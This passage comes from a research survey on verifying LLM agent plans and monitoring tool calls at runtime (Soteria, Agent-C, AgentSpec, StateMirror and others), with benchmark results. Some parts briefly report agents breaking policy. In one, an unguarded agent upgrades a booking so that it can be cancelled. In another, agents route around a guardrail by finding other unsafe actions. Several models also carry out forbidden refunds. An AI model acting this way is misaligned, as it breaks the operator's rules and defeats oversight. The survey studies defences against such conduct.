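| GPT-4o | GPT-4o | 55.3% | 85.4% | 47.2% |
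| GPT-4o | o3-mini | 82.1% | 91.7% | 75.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 81.3% | 82.1% | 66.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | Qwen 2.5 72B | 79.5% | 85.3% | 67.8% |

Changing only the matching model from GPT-4o to o3-mini raised the share of correct matches by 27 percentage points. But in a later version of ACE, GPT-4o alone found the right app in 84.3% of cases, and the two models together reached about 85% overall. GPT-4o's low score in the first version therefore wasn't due only to the model's limits, and changes to the prompts or the rest of the system probably mattered too.

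Each of these cases needs only one app, and the scores don't measure whether the user got a useful answer. Later tests included questions about a small database with 17 tools, and a single question could require several of them. ACE answered 81% of these questions correctly with GPT-4o and 86% with GPT-4.1. The planner received a short, trusted description of the environment, which probably helped it invent suitable apps. Matching can be expensive because ACE may need a model call for every pair on the shortlist. With 26 tools installed, a request cost 27 to 55 cents.

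#### Two failures

Li and colleagues describe a failed case in which a user asks, "Find my future flight." The planner invents an app that searches for flights by origin, destination and date. The installed app searches existing reservations, which is probably what the user meant, but the matching model rejects it because the descriptions differ.

The rejection was correct, since an app that searches reservations can't find new flights, but the mistake was in the invented app. A planner that had seen the installed app might have understood the request, so hiding the tools also removes a clue to what users mean.

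In another case, the match was right but the conversion code failed. The user wanted details of a file in online storage. The code correctly joined the folder and the file name into one path, then looked for the file's size at the top level of the reply, where the app's description placed it. The size was actually one level down, and the run ended with an error.

### SPA without sight of the tools

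Girrens and Wang gave SPA a similar abstract mode, in which the planner works only with invented tools. A mapping step then looks for an installed tool to match each one, and if any tool in the plan has no match, SPA stops before running anything. This mode did much worse on the AgentDojo tasks:

| | Planner sees the installed tools | Planner sees only invented tools |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed, no flow checks | 53.0% | 14.1% |
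| Tasks completed, with flow checks | 29.0% | 6.7% |
| Runs that failed at matching | none | about 75% |

Only 9% to 12% of the abstract runs reached execution, and no travel task succeeded. Some of the completed tasks may be ones that AgentDojo marks complete even if the agent does nothing.

The small model, the similarity threshold and the limit on candidates may all have contributed. Girrens and Wang tried only one of each, so their results can't show how much each mattered.

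gpt-5.4-nano wrote the plans and presumably also invented the tools and wrote the conversion code. The first ACE results suggest that a better matching model can help a great deal. But most of gpt-5.4-nano's plans reached execution when it could see the tools, so it wasn't too weak to write a plan. The extra work of abstract mode may have been harder for it.

SPA ignores an installed tool if the similarity score between its description and the invented tool's description is below 0.6, so a suitable tool that scores 0.59 never reaches the mapping model. Typical scores differ between the models that compute them, so a threshold of 0.6 may be lenient with one model and strict with another.

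SPA also considers at most three candidates for each invented tool, which is a tight limit when many tools are similar. AgentDojo's travel tasks, for example, have separate tools for hotels' prices, addresses and reviews, and similar sets for restaurants and car hire. The right tool could easily rank fourth or lower, which may partly explain why every travel task failed.

Some matches would fail even with a larger model and looser settings. Both SPA and ACE match each invented tool with a single installed tool. If the planner invents a tool that returns hotels with their prices and ratings, but the installed tools return these separately, no single tool fits, even though a combination would. SPA's mapping model also has to reject a tool that can't supply a required output field, even if the plan never uses that field.

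Plans with more tools are also more likely to fail at matching. If each invented tool independently has a 76% chance of being matched, all the tools in a five-tool plan are matched only $0.76^5 \approx 25\%$ of the time. SPA could therefore fail at matching in 75% of runs even if its success rate for a single tool were close to ACE's. The settings probably explain part of the 39-point gap in completed tasks, but they are unlikely to explain all of it.

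These tests also didn't measure the main benefit of abstract mode, which is that hiding the tools protects the planner against false tool descriptions. The benchmark tampered only with the tools' results.

### Choosing the tool late

As a compromise, the planner can see what kinds of tools exist but leave the choice of a particular tool until its step is about to run. *TaReD* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) organises the tools into a tree for this purpose, with broad functions such as shopping near the top, narrower ones such as managing orders below them, and individual tools at the ends of the branches. Each tool has a contract that specifies its inputs, outputs, preconditions and effects.

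The agent explores the branches that look relevant and divides the task into stages that fit the functions it finds there. If a stage is still too complex, the agent divides it again. When a stage is simple enough to run, the agent reads the full contracts of the tools it needs and fills in the arguments.

Mao and colleagues tested this on difficult tasks from AppWorld, a simulated environment with 457 tools in nine applications. On average, the agent saw some information about 34 tools and read the full contracts of 11.

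| Agent | How it finds tools | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| TaReD | tree | 69.3% |
| TaReD | shortlist that can grow during the task | 58.7% |
| TaReD | short descriptions of all 457 tools | 52.0% |
| TaReD | fixed shortlist | 51.3% |
| ReAct | fixed shortlist | 51.3% |
| Plan-and-Solve, which writes a whole plan in prose first | fixed shortlist | 29.3% |

With a fixed shortlist, TaReD did no better than ReAct, so its advantage depends on how it finds tools. In 12% of tasks, there was strong evidence that a fixed shortlist had left out a tool the agent needed. But the experiments varied how the agent found tools, not when it read their contracts, so they don't show whether choosing tools late helps. TaReD also lets tool descriptions influence the plan, which ACE prevents, and its tree search takes extra model calls.

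Choosing a tool late can leave more tools to choose from. Once the agent knows that a customer is due $120, both `Card-Pay` and `Bank-Pay` fit, and `Card-Pay` is faster. But waiting is risky when an earlier step is irreversible. If `Card-Pay` were the airline's only payment tool, the agent could cancel a $300 booking and then discover that it couldn't pay the refund. To avoid this, the harness could check before the cancellation that some installed tool covers every refund the plan might require, and choose the tool once it knows the amount.

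### Separate interfaces for robots

*Enabling Extensible Embodied Capabilities with Tools* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar separation to robots. Its Embodied Tool Protocol keeps a registry of more than 100 tools for tasks such as recognising objects and planning movements. Each entry describes what the tool does, when it applies, and the format of its inputs and outputs. The agent searches the registry for a capability, then uses the format in the entry to write the call. The software behind an entry can be a trained model, a conventional algorithm or a mix of both, and a developer can replace it without changing how the agent calls it.

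The tools raised average success rates across eight models by 31 percentage points on a set of household tasks and 36 points on navigation, but only 7 points on handling objects. These figures compare agents with and without tools, so they don't measure the effect of replacing one tool with another.

A plan can fail when one tool replaces another, even if both have the same interface. Two programs that locate a cup in a camera image may have the same input and output types, while one finds the cup much more often. An accurate contract for either program can guarantee only a success rate. For a sound match, the required capability would have to include the success rate that the plan needs.

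### Replacing a tool and keeping the plan

One of the main reasons to separate capabilities from tools is to keep plans working when a tool is replaced. Researchers could test this by replacing one tool in a working plan with another that matches the required capability, then running the plan again with no other changes. Nobody seems to have published such a test for LLM agents.

Some published tests come close to showing whether an existing plan still works after its tools change. In Vieira da Silva and colleagues' test, a user of the manufacturing assistant reported a defective conveyor. The assistant removed the conveyor from the capability model, and the planner replaced the old plan with a new one that used other machines. Kim and Kang's experiment with tool versions kept the original calls, but it covered only single calls, so it doesn't show whether the later steps of a plan would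 still work with the new tool's results.

A useful test would also include tools that should fail the match, such as `Card-Pay` for refunds of up to $500. The results for ACE and SPA mostly measure how often the system failed to find a suitable tool. They give little evidence of how often it accepted an unsuitable one, which could be much more harmful when the tool moves money. If both sides have formal contracts, a harness could reduce this risk by letting a language model propose the tool and the conversion code, then having a solver check them against the matching rule.

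## Verifying a plan against rules before any tool runs

A tool can match a step and still be the wrong one to call at that point in the plan. Many of the rules in the airline example from He and colleagues cover more than one call. For instance, an agent may cancel a reservation only after checking that none of its flights has flown. Their system, Soteria, checks the whole plan against such rules before the agent calls any tool, then checks each call again during the run.

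Soteria has two kinds of conditions. A tool contract covers a single call, and a policy rule covers the whole sequence of calls. The flown check has to be a policy rule because a precondition in Soteria can mention only the call's own inputs:

$$\forall c \in \text{Cancel-Resv}\;\; \exists c' \in \text{No-Flown}:\;\; c' \prec c \,\land\, c'.\text{rid} = c.\text{rid} \,\land\, c'.\text{result} = \text{true}$$

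In words, every cancellation $c$ needs an earlier flown check $c'$ on the same reservation that returned true, meaning that no flight has flown.

A language model drafts the contracts and rules from the airline's policy and the tool definitions. A person then goes through the policy clause by clause, corrects the drafts and adds what is missing. The airline can use the same rules for every request.

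### A plan as a graph of states

Soteria's planner, also a language model, writes each plan as a guarded transition system. This is a graph whose nodes, called states, are stages of the task. Its edges, called transitions, each perform at most one action, such as a tool call. When a state has several outgoing transitions, each has a guard, a condition on the data collected so far that must be true for the plan to take that transition. The plan ends in an accepting state if it completes the task and in a halting state if it can't safely continue.

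He and colleagues give this plan as an example of a faulty one (shown here in a shorter notation):

```
LOOKUP       resv = Get-Resv(rid)            -> CHECK_AGE
CHECK_AGE    hrs = Hours-Diff(resv.ts, now)  -> CHECK_RULES
CHECK_RULES  if hrs <= 24                    -> DO_CANCEL
             else                            -> NOT_PERMITTED
DO_CANCEL    res = Cancel-Resv(rid, reason)  -> DONE
```

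`DONE` is an accepting state and `NOT_PERMITTED` is a halting state. The plan correctly refuses to cancel old bookings, but it never calls `No-Flown`.

This language is richer than SPA's. A guard can join conditions with "and" or do arithmetic. A step can also ask a language model to make a judgment, such as choosing a suitable flight, if the plan states a condition that the answer must satisfy. The proof assumes that the answer satisfies this condition, and the harness tests this during the run.

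### Carrying facts forward

The verifier attaches a formula $\Sigma(s)$ to each state $s$, describing every combination of values that the plan's variables could have there. If a transition from $s$ to $s'$ has guard $g$ and calls tool $a$ with arguments $v$ and result $r$, it contributes

$$\Sigma_{s \to s'} = \Sigma(s) \land g \land Q_a(v, r),$$

where $Q_a$ is the tool's postcondition. If several transitions lead to the same state, the verifier joins their formulas with "or", since the plan could have arrived by any of them. In the airline plan, the formula at `CHECK_RULES` contains the postconditions of `Get-Resv` and `Hours-Diff`, and the formula at `DO_CANCEL` adds $\text{hrs} \le 24$.

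Before each call, these facts must imply the tool's precondition:

$$\Sigma(s) \land g \Rightarrow P_a(v).$$

The plan must also never get stuck. If a state's outgoing guards are $g_1, \ldots, g_n$, the verifier requires

$$\Sigma(s) \Rightarrow g_1 \lor \cdots \lor g_n.$$

The guards at `CHECK_RULES` pass because "else" covers everything over 24 hours. If the planner had written `hrs < 24` and `hrs > 24`, the check would fail because neither guard is true at exactly 24 hours. The verifier also rejects plans with an unreachable state, because such a state usually means the planner made a mistake.

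Soteria translates these conditions for Dafny, an automatic program verifier, and allows it up to ten seconds per state. The faulty plan can pass all these checks because none of them detects calls missing from the plan.

### The check that rejects the plan

To prove rules about sequences of tool calls, the verifier keeps extra records that exist only in the proof. It numbers the steps, logs calls to each tool that a rule mentions, and tracks which tools' results contributed to each variable. At every end state, Dafny must prove that the logs satisfy every policy rule.

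When a run of the faulty plan ends in `DONE`, the `Cancel-Resv` log has one entry and the `No-Flown` log is empty. The rule requires a `No-Flown` entry when there is a cancellation, so the proof fails and Soteria rejects the plan. The path to `NOT_PERMITTED` satisfies the rule because it contains no cancellation.

Soteria tells the planner which rule failed, suggests how to fix it and asks for a new plan. In the main tests, the planner could try again up to eight times. This version would satisfy the rule:

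```
LOOKUP       resv = Get-Resv(rid)            -> CHECK_FLOWN
CHECK_FLOWN  ok = No-Flown(rid)              -> CHECK_AGE
CHECK_AGE    hrs = Hours-Diff(resv.ts, now)  -> CHECK_RULES
CHECK_RULES  if ok and hrs <= 24             -> DO_CANCEL
             else                            -> NOT_PERMITTED
DO_CANCEL    res = Cancel-Resv(rid, reason)  -> DONE
```

The plan had to call `No-Flown` and also test its result in `CHECK_RULES`. If `CHECK_RULES` had still tested only the hours, the log would have contained a flown check whose result could be false, and Dafny couldn't have proved the rule. The plain list of five calls for RES123 had the same fault.

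Another of Soteria's example rules requires a refund amount to come from a lookup of the same reservation. The verifier checks only part of this rule, because it records which tool a value came from but not which call. A plan that looked up both RES123 and RES456, then refunded RES123 with the amount paid for RES456, would pass. So would a plan that refunded twice the right amount, because that number also derives from the lookup. A rule that requires the refund to equal the amount on the reservation's record would catch both errors. The airline rules in the experiments use such comparisons to link values between calls.

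### Reusing verified sub-plans

A request such as "cancel my reservation and refund me" combines two standard procedures. Soteria keeps a library of sub-plans for such procedures, each verified in advance and with its own contract. The contract for cancelling requires a valid reservation ID and guarantees that the reservation ends up cancelled, or unchanged if the rules forbid cancelling it. The planner calls a sub-plan as if it were a tool and states what to do if the sub-plan succeeds or halts.

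When the verifier checks the larger plan, it uses only the sub-plan's contract and ignores the steps inside. This keeps the proofs small. He and colleagues compared planning with and without the library on the airline tasks, using GPT-5.4-mini:

| | With sub-plans | Without sub-plans |
|---|---|---|
| Median size of a plan | 8 states | 11 states |
| Plans verified at the first attempt | 48.5% | 23.3% |
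| Plans verified within the retry limit | 65 of 68 | 38 of 60 |

Sub-plans also made the remaining failures easier to repair. Most were syntax errors, whereas without sub-plans the planner often broke the same rule on each retry, and fixing that meant redesigning the plan.

But a verifier that ignores the inside of sub-plans can miss violations involving calls in two different sub-plans. Suppose one sub-plan upgrades a booking, another cancels it, and a rule forbids doing both. The verifier could detect the problem only if the sub-plans' contracts mentioned the upgrade and the cancellation.

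### Checking again during the run

A verified plan doesn't guarantee a correct run, because the model that carries it out can depart from it. Some plans also remain partly unverified after the last retry. Soteria then uses the plan with the most successful checks and warns the model about the rules it could not prove the plan follows.

Before the harness runs a call, a monitor adds the proposed call to the log of real calls and evaluates the rules on the extended log. If the model proposes cancelling RES123 before checking the flights, the monitor blocks the call and returns a message that `No-Flown` must come first. The model can then run the check and retry the cancellation. The monitor doesn't need a solver because the log contains actual values. It also checks each call's result against the tool's postcondition. If that check fails, the run ends because the proofs relied on a contract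 that turned out to be false.

The plan helps the model recover from a blocked call. Soteria shows the plan as a flowchart of the remaining steps and removes branches as results come in. Once `Hours-Diff` returns 26, the cancellation branch disappears. The model can still make calls outside the plan if they break no rule, such as looking up reservation RES456 if the customer also asks about it. Soteria's strict mode would block this lookup because it permits only the calls the plan allows at the current state.

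Some rules require a later action, such as reading a file back after writing it. Blocking a call can't make the agent take that action, so the verifier checks that every path through the plan contains it. When the task ends, the monitor checks whether any required action is missing.

### Results on 207 tasks

He et al. tested Soteria on 50 airline tasks and 114 retail tasks from $\tau^2$-bench, and on 43 tasks from Toolathlon that mostly involve files and documents. Writing the rules took a few hours per benchmark and produced 24, 33 and 41 formulas respectively. The baselines were the same models without a guardrail, NeMo Guardrails (where a language model judges each call), and AgentSpec and Agent Behavioral Contracts, which both check written rules during the run.

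Soteria's runs never broke a rule, while no baseline kept more than 93% of its runs free of violations on any benchmark. The paper counts a task as a success only if the agent completes it without a violation. By that measure, Soteria beat every baseline with every model. The table adds the highest completion rate of any baseline when runs with violations also count:

| Benchmark and model | Soteria | Best baseline, runs without violations | Best baseline, all completed tasks |
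|---|---|---|---|
| Airline, GPT-5.4-mini | 60.0% | 50.0% | 60.0% |
| Airline, Gemini 3 Flash | 62.0% | 36.0% | 56.0% |
| Airline, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 70.0% | 30.0% | 58.0% |
| Airline, Claude Opus 4.6 | 88.0% | 56.0% | 70.0% |
| Retail, GPT-5.4-mini | 35.1% | 20.2% | 28.1% |
| Retail, Gemini 3 Flash | 45.6% | 38.6% | 42.1% |
| Retail, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.1% | 31.6% | 38.6% |
| Retail, Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.4% | 46.5% | 53.5% |
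| Toolathlon, GPT-5.4-mini | 11.6% | 2.3% | 11.6% |
| Toolathlon, Gemini 3 Flash | 16.3% | 2.3% | 16.3% |
| Toolathlon, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 9.3% | 4.7% | 20.9% |
| Toolathlon, Claude Opus 4.6 | 18.6% | 11.6% | 30.2% |

Much of Soteria's lead comes from excluding runs with violations. That is reasonable for an airline, which would not want to count an improper cancellation as a success. But even with those runs included, Soteria had more completions on the retail tasks and most of the airline tasks, so the rules didn't simply make the agent more cautious.

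Opus's gain on the retail tasks, the largest, may partly reflect the low reasoning effort that He and colleagues set for the models. Without guardrails, Opus made the expected change in only 57% of the tasks that needed one and handed 23 tasks to a human. With a plan that specified when to act, it always made the change. Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.6 reports 91.9% on the retail tasks at maximum effort, without Soteria. That figure doesn't take account of He and colleagues' rules, but it suggests that more reasoning could give much of the same benefit.

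Soteria's advantage over AgentSpec is also uncertain with the smallest model, GPT-5.4-mini. In five runs of the airline tasks, with three planner retries instead of eight, Soteria averaged 50.8% and AgentSpec 48.0%, with overlapping 95% confidence intervals.

On Toolathlon, Opus completed 8 tasks with Soteria and 13 without guardrails, although only 5 of those 13 runs followed all the rules. Many of these rules require good working habits, such as listing the directory before writing a file and reading the file back afterwards. A run that produces the right file without these steps counts as a failure, which is harder to justify than failing a run that cancels a partly flown trip. Soteria also made agents write less often. Gemini made 281 writes without guardrails and 62 with Soteria, which gave it fewer chances to break a rule about writing.

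Soteria usually costs more than running an agent without guardrails because it writes a new plan at each turn of a conversation. With Opus, the cost of an airline task rose from $0.32 to $0.80. With GPT-5.4-mini, the cost rose from about $0.03 to $0.125. On Toolathlon tasks, which need only one plan, Soteria reduced the cost with Opus from $0.97 to $0.43.

### What 100% conformance means

The monitor enforces the same formulas that the researchers used to count violations, so a score of 100% shows that the monitor works, but not that the formulas express the airline's policy. He and colleagues also corrected wrongly written rules and added missing ones while auditing the results. A company should do the same, but these changes mean that the final rules benefited from experience with the test tasks. Rules written in a few hours for a new domain would probably contain more mistakes.

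Even the published formulas have gaps. The airline's policy lets an insured customer cancel for health or weather reasons, but the formula checks only for insurance, so an insured customer who had changed their mind would also pass. Another rule sets compensation at $100 per passenger for a cancelled flight and $50 for a delayed one. Its formula accepts either amount in both cases, so the agent could pay $100 per passenger for a delay without a recorded violation.

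The 24 airline formulas also don't forbid upgrading a booking to business class in order to cancel it, although He and colleagues criticise an unguarded agent for doing this in one of the airline tasks. An agent could upgrade the booking, look it up again, confirm that no flight had flown, and then cancel it with a perfect conformance score.

### How much the static check adds

He and colleagues also added Soteria's parts one at a time on the airline tasks. "Success" again means completing a task without a violation.

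| Version | GPT-5.4-mini, success | GPT-5.4-mini, violations | Gemini 3 Flash, success | Gemini 3 Flash, violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan without verification | 44% | 13 | 32% | 27 |
| With verification | 46% | 10 | 32% | 24 |
| With sub-plans as well | 50% | 12 | 38% | 22 |
| With the monitor as well | 60% | 0 | 62% | 0 |

Verifying the plan prevented only three violations with each model, and the monitor eliminated the rest. The small effect of verification makes sense because the model could ignore the plan. A proof that the plan always checks the flights does little if the model skips the check. Soteria's strict mode would make the proof more useful, but the published experiments don't test that mode.

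The ablation also does not test the monitor with an unverified plan, a combination that might do nearly as well as the full system. AgentSpec, which has a monitor but no plan, came within three points of Soteria in the repeated runs with GPT-5.4-mini. It was far behind with the other models, so a plan probably helps them, but it is unclear whether the plan has to be verified.

As with SPA, the best reason for checking a plan before it runs is that a monitor may act too late, blocking the refund after the agent has cancelled the booking. Counting violations doesn't measure this benefit, because a run that stops halfway can still satisfy every rule.

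### Checking plans written in ordinary language

Soteria's planner has to write in a formal language. *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods* (Ramani, Tawosi and colleagues, 2025) instead starts with plans in plain English and uses a language model to translate them for a model checker. A model checker is a program that searches the states a system can reach for one that breaks a stated property.

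The translation turns each fact in the plan, such as whether a program has been compiled, into a true-or-false variable. Each action becomes a rule for changing these variables, with its preconditions as guards, and an extra "stage" variable keeps the actions in order. The goal becomes the temporal formula $F(\text{goal})$, which means the goal holds at some point. If an action's precondition is false when its stage comes, its effects don't happen, and the checker should find that the plan never reaches the goal.

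Ramani and colleagues tested this on planning problems where they already knew which plans were valid. They also asked the same models to judge the plans directly:

| Model and method | Accuracy | No verdict | Time per plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with the model checker | 52.1% | 34.6% | 15.8 s |
| GPT-4o judging directly | 80.4% | 0% | 7.9 s |
| GPT-5 with the model checker | 95.9% | 6.9% | 47.1 s |
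| GPT-5 judging directly | 99.6% | 0% | 15.3 s |

The accuracy figures exclude plans whose translations were too badly formed for the checker to return a verdict. Counting those as errors would lower GPT-5's accuracy with the checker to about 89%. Both models did better and ran faster without the checker.

The checker was probably not at fault. It can reliably check a property of a formal model, but the language model had to write both the property and the formal model. Some of GPT-5's translations passed verification without fully reflecting the original plan. GPT-5 also judged these planning problems almost perfectly on its own, which left little for a checker to improve. A formal check has a clearer advantage when people review the rules once and then reuse them for many plans, as in Soteria.

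*VeriPlan* (Lee, Porfirio and colleagues, 2025) helps people with everyday planning, such as organising a week or cooking several dishes at once. A language model turns the user's request into temporal rules, using templates for common constraints such as fixed times and sequences. It then translates the rules back into ordinary language for the user to confirm or correct. A model checker compares the plan with the confirmed rules and returns any violations to the language model, which has three attempts to produce a valid plan.

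Users can also set how strict each rule is. VeriPlan checks the plan against a sample of the rules and is less likely to include those with lower settings, so the same plan can pass one check and fail another. Four of the twelve people in the user study found the effect of the settings unclear.

Participants rated the full system more useful than a plain language model and rated its output better. Without the step for reviewing rules, five people gave up after at most two attempts because the system had misread their rules and they couldn't correct it. The study measured people's opinions of the plans, so it doesn't show how many plans were correct.

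Translating a rule back into English can also hide a mistake. VeriPlan's template for "there is a dinner party on Wednesday at 6:00 PM" uses the operator $F$, which allows the dinner to happen at any later time, so a plan with the dinner on Thursday could satisfy the formula. If the system displayed the rule as "dinner party on Wednesday at 6:00 PM", the user would confirm it without seeing the error.

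### Long plans and many branches

Dantas and colleagues, who mostly surveyed work up to May 2026, report that verified systems handle plans of about 5 to 30 actions. Fixing a bug in a large program can take hundreds. A formal model with $n$ true-or-false variables can have up to $2^n$ states, so 30 variables allow more than a billion. Model checkers have ways to avoid visiting each state separately, but these don't always work.

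Branches cause a similar problem. Suppose a plan has 20 yes-or-no decisions, and the two branches from each decision rejoin before the next. The plan may have fewer than 100 states, but it has $2^{20}$, or about a million, paths. Soteria's formula for a state has to cover every path to that state, so in the worst case the formula doubles in size after each decision. Dafny may then run out of time on a correct plan.

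*Agentproof* (2026) avoids much of this growth by ignoring most of the data. It checks fixed workflow graphs, where a developer lays out the possible steps in advance. It turns each rule into a small automaton, a machine that moves between a few states as events occur. For the flown check, the automaton could have three states: "not checked", "checked" and "violated". The verifier explores pairs of a workflow step and an automaton state. If the workflow can reach a cancellation while the automaton is in "not checked", it breaks the rule.

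A workflow with $G$ steps and an automaton with $D$ states form at most $G \times D$ step-state pairs, however many routes lead to them. Dantas and colleagues report that *Agentproof* checks graphs of up to 5,000 nodes in under a second. In a test on 18 workflows, it found structural defects in 27% and missing human approval steps in 55%.

The verifier is this fast because it leaves out detail. The automaton for the flown check would record that the agent had called `No-Flown`, but not whether the call concerned the same reservation. The verifier might also report a violation on a route that the workflow's own conditions rule out.

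Loops are another obstacle. Soteria rejects any plan that returns to an earlier state, because its proof goes through the states in order and has to end. Its plans can act on every item in a list, but they can't keep searching for flights until they find one under $300. *Agentproof* can explore a loop because it has only a limited number of pairs to visit, but the developer still has to specify the workflow beforehand.

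An agent can't plan all of an exploratory task, such as finding the cause of a double charge, before it runs any tools. It can write and verify a short plan, run it, and then write another based on what it found. Each short plan may pass by itself even if the plans together break a rule, as when one upgrades a booking and the next cancels it. To catch this, the verifier would have to check each new plan together with the log of earlier calls, or the runtime monitor would have to check the rule across the whole run.

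## Checking steps and results while the agent runs

A proof about a plan assumes that every contract is true and every fact is current, which can only be checked during the run. By the time the airline's agent reaches the cancellation, the plane may have left. The refund tool may return a confirmation although no money has moved, or the agent may tell the customer that everything is done when it has skipped a step. To find these faults, software has to check before each call, after each result and at the end of the run.

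### Rules that fire before a call

A simple runtime rule consists of an event, a condition and a response. AgentSpec, one of the baselines in Soteria's tests, uses rules of this kind. In an example from Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, an agent can transfer money to the user's son Bob without asking, but any transfer to somebody outside the family needs the user's approval. For the airline, a rule could look like this:

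```
rule @check_flown_first
trigger Cancel-Resv
check !flown_check_passed
enforce llm_self_examine
end
```

The trigger can be a proposed action, a change in the environment or the end of the task. `flown_check_passed` is a Python function that somebody has to supply. It receives the user's request and the run so far, and here it would look for an earlier `No-Flown` call that returned true for the same reservation. If it finds none, AgentSpec tells the model which rule it broke and lets it choose another action. Other rules can stop the agent, ask the user or carry out a preset action.

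In tests with a simulated household robot, handwritten rules prevented every hazardous task in ten categories, but the share of harmless tasks that the robot completed fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. One rule lets the robot pour liquid only onto objects listed as safe to get wet, so an incomplete list would block harmless actions. Rules that OpenAI's o1 wrote from examples stopped 87% of a coding agent's risky programs and prevented traffic violations in five of eight driving scenarios.

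### Rules about earlier calls

AgentSpec's language has no notation for order, so a rule like the flown check depends on whatever code is inside the function. Agent-C, by Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, writes the order into the rule itself. In its notation, the flown check would be roughly:

```
before(
  Cancel-Resv(rid=rid), state(flown_flights(rid)) == 0,
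  f:No-Flown(rid=rid), output(f) == true
)
```

The last line requires an earlier flown check on the same reservation. Rules can also read the tools' current data through `state`, as in the first line. Agent-C could therefore use current flight data to decide whether the flown check applies or whether its answer is still right. As written, though, the rule demands a flown check only when the count is zero, and it would let a half-flown trip through. The condition has to move to the other side:

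```
before(
  Cancel-Resv(rid=rid), True,
  f:No-Flown(rid=rid),
  output(f) == true && state(flown_flights(rid)) == 0
)
```

Now every cancellation needs an earlier check that returned true, and the current count must still be zero. The two versions differ only in the position of one condition, and a solver would enforce either perfectly.

Agent-C keeps a log $\tau$ of calls, results and tool data. When the model proposes a call, Agent-C adds it to the log and has a solver test whether $\tau \land \Psi$ is satisfiable, where $\Psi$ represents the rules. If it isn't, no continuation of the run could satisfy the rules, and the model has to propose something else. With open models, Agent-C can run this check while the model is still writing the call, and go back to change a single argument. Kamath and colleagues prove that if the log satisfies the rules, it still does after any call Agent-C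 allows. If the model runs out of attempts, the harness inserts a call that does nothing, so the proof doesn't guarantee that the task gets done.

They tested Agent-C on retail and airline tasks from $\tau$-bench, the predecessor of $\tau^2$-bench. These are the percentages of tasks that agents completed without breaking a rule:

| Model and tasks | No guardrail | AgentSpec | Agent-C |
|---|---|---|---|
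| Qwen3-32B, retail | 25.5 | 37.4 | 53.3 |
| Qwen3-32B, airline | 17.3 | 38.7 | 35.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, retail | 76.5 | | 80.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, airline | 42.0 | | 43.5 |
| GPT-5, retail | 71.0 | | 73.6 |
| GPT-5, airline | 38.0 | | 42.8 |

Agent-C's runs never broke a rule, but like the score of Soteria's monitor, this result covers only the rules somebody wrote. Agent-C helped the stronger models little on ordinary tasks, but it helped more when simulated customers demanded something forbidden, such as a refund to a different account. In 17 such retail tasks, Sonnet 4.5 did the harmful thing 29% of the time without a guardrail and never with Agent-C. With Qwen3-32B, Agent-C raised the average time for an ordinary task from 333 seconds to 480.

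Blocking unsafe calls doesn't always help an agent finish its task properly. Dantas and colleagues describe a $\tau$-bench study in which a guardrail blocked 94% of unsafe actions, yet in most settings agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. They call this effect the verifier tax and note that the evidence comes from a single study. Agent-C's results suggest that it can be avoided, at least when the rules cover the alternative routes and the model is told why its call failed.

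### Violations an agent can repair

*Agent Behavioral Contracts* (Bhardwaj, 2026) separates hard rules, which the agent must never break, from soft rules, which it may break briefly. For the airline, "never cancel a partly flown trip" would be hard and "keep a professional tone" would be soft, so a monitor shouldn't end a run because of one curt message. A contract lists conditions for starting, rules about states, rules about actions, and recovery steps for broken soft rules.

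The contract has three parameters, $p$, $\delta$ and $k$. With probability at least $p$, the agent must break no hard rule during the session. Also with probability at least $p$, it must recover within $k$ steps whenever the share of soft rules it satisfies drops below $1-\delta$. For example, with ten soft rules, $\delta = 0.1$ and $k = 3$, the agent may break one soft rule at any time, but if it is breaking two at once, it has three steps to recover.

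In 1,980 sessions with seven models, compliance with hard rules ranged from 88% to 100%. The monitor found 5.2 to 6.8 soft violations per session that agents without contracts missed. Those agents had no monitor, so the figure shows that the monitor detects violations but not that it improves behaviour.

A contract can also state what the agent needs from its environment. In an example from *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026), the contract assumes that a policy service supplies valid refund limits and requires the agent to stay within them. If the service sends a wrong limit, the monitor can trace the bad refund to the service, so the agent's prompt doesn't need to change.

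### False assumptions about the workspace

Coding agents often try to open files that don't exist or import functions that a library doesn't have. *StateMirror* (Shan, Huo and colleagues, 2026) examined 4,398 runs of a coding agent and found at least one such call in 43.9% of them. The share was 46.6% among failed runs and 32.3% among successful ones. About 8% of all calls rested on a false assumption, and more than 85% of these concerned files or Python names. When the agent recovered, it typically needed three steps and 22,400 tokens.

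StateMirror checks these assumptions before the call runs. If an agent proposes `python reproduce.py`, the program works out that this file must exist in the current folder and looks for it. It also reads the script and checks that every module the script imports is available. It only reads from the workspace, uses no language model, and lets a call pass if it can't determine an assumption from the code. These are its results on 2,508 actions that people had labelled:

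| | StateMirror warned | No warning | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action with a false assumption | 1,011 | 390 | 1,401 |
| Other action | 64 | 1,043 | 1,107 |

StateMirror caught 72% of the faulty actions, and 94% of its warnings were right. The best of three language models found 749 of the faulty actions and raised 330 false alarms. That model typically took 18 seconds per action, compared with 1.5 milliseconds for StateMirror. Most of StateMirror's misses came from assumptions it couldn't extract, such as a file name buried in a library call. Many false alarms concerned files that the action itself, or an earlier step, would create during the run.

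More than half the actions in this test were faulty, far more than in ordinary work. If 8% of calls were faulty and StateMirror's rates stayed the same, about half its warnings would be false alarms. The true share of false alarms may be lower, because Shan and colleagues collected the test actions by searching for errors, and ordinary valid calls are probably easier to recognise.

In live runs, the agent corrected its call after 97.8% of warnings. On 79 affected tasks, StateMirror cut running time by 15.8% and tokens by 11.8%. The agent didn't solve more tasks, which makes sense because most of the flagged calls would have failed with an error anyway. For the airline, the equivalent check would catch a reservation number that doesn't exist, but not a real one that belongs to somebody else.

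### Checks on each result

A tool's contract describes what the tool always promises, but a plan may need something more specific from a particular step. In VeriMAP, by Xu, Mitra and colleagues (2025), in *Verification-Aware Planning for Multi-Agent Systems*, the planner writes the acceptance checks for each subtask along with the plan. If the result has a definite form, the check is a Python assertion. For the airline's refund step, it could be:

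```
assert refund["reservation_id"] == "RES123"
assert refund["amount"] == reservation["amount_paid"]
```

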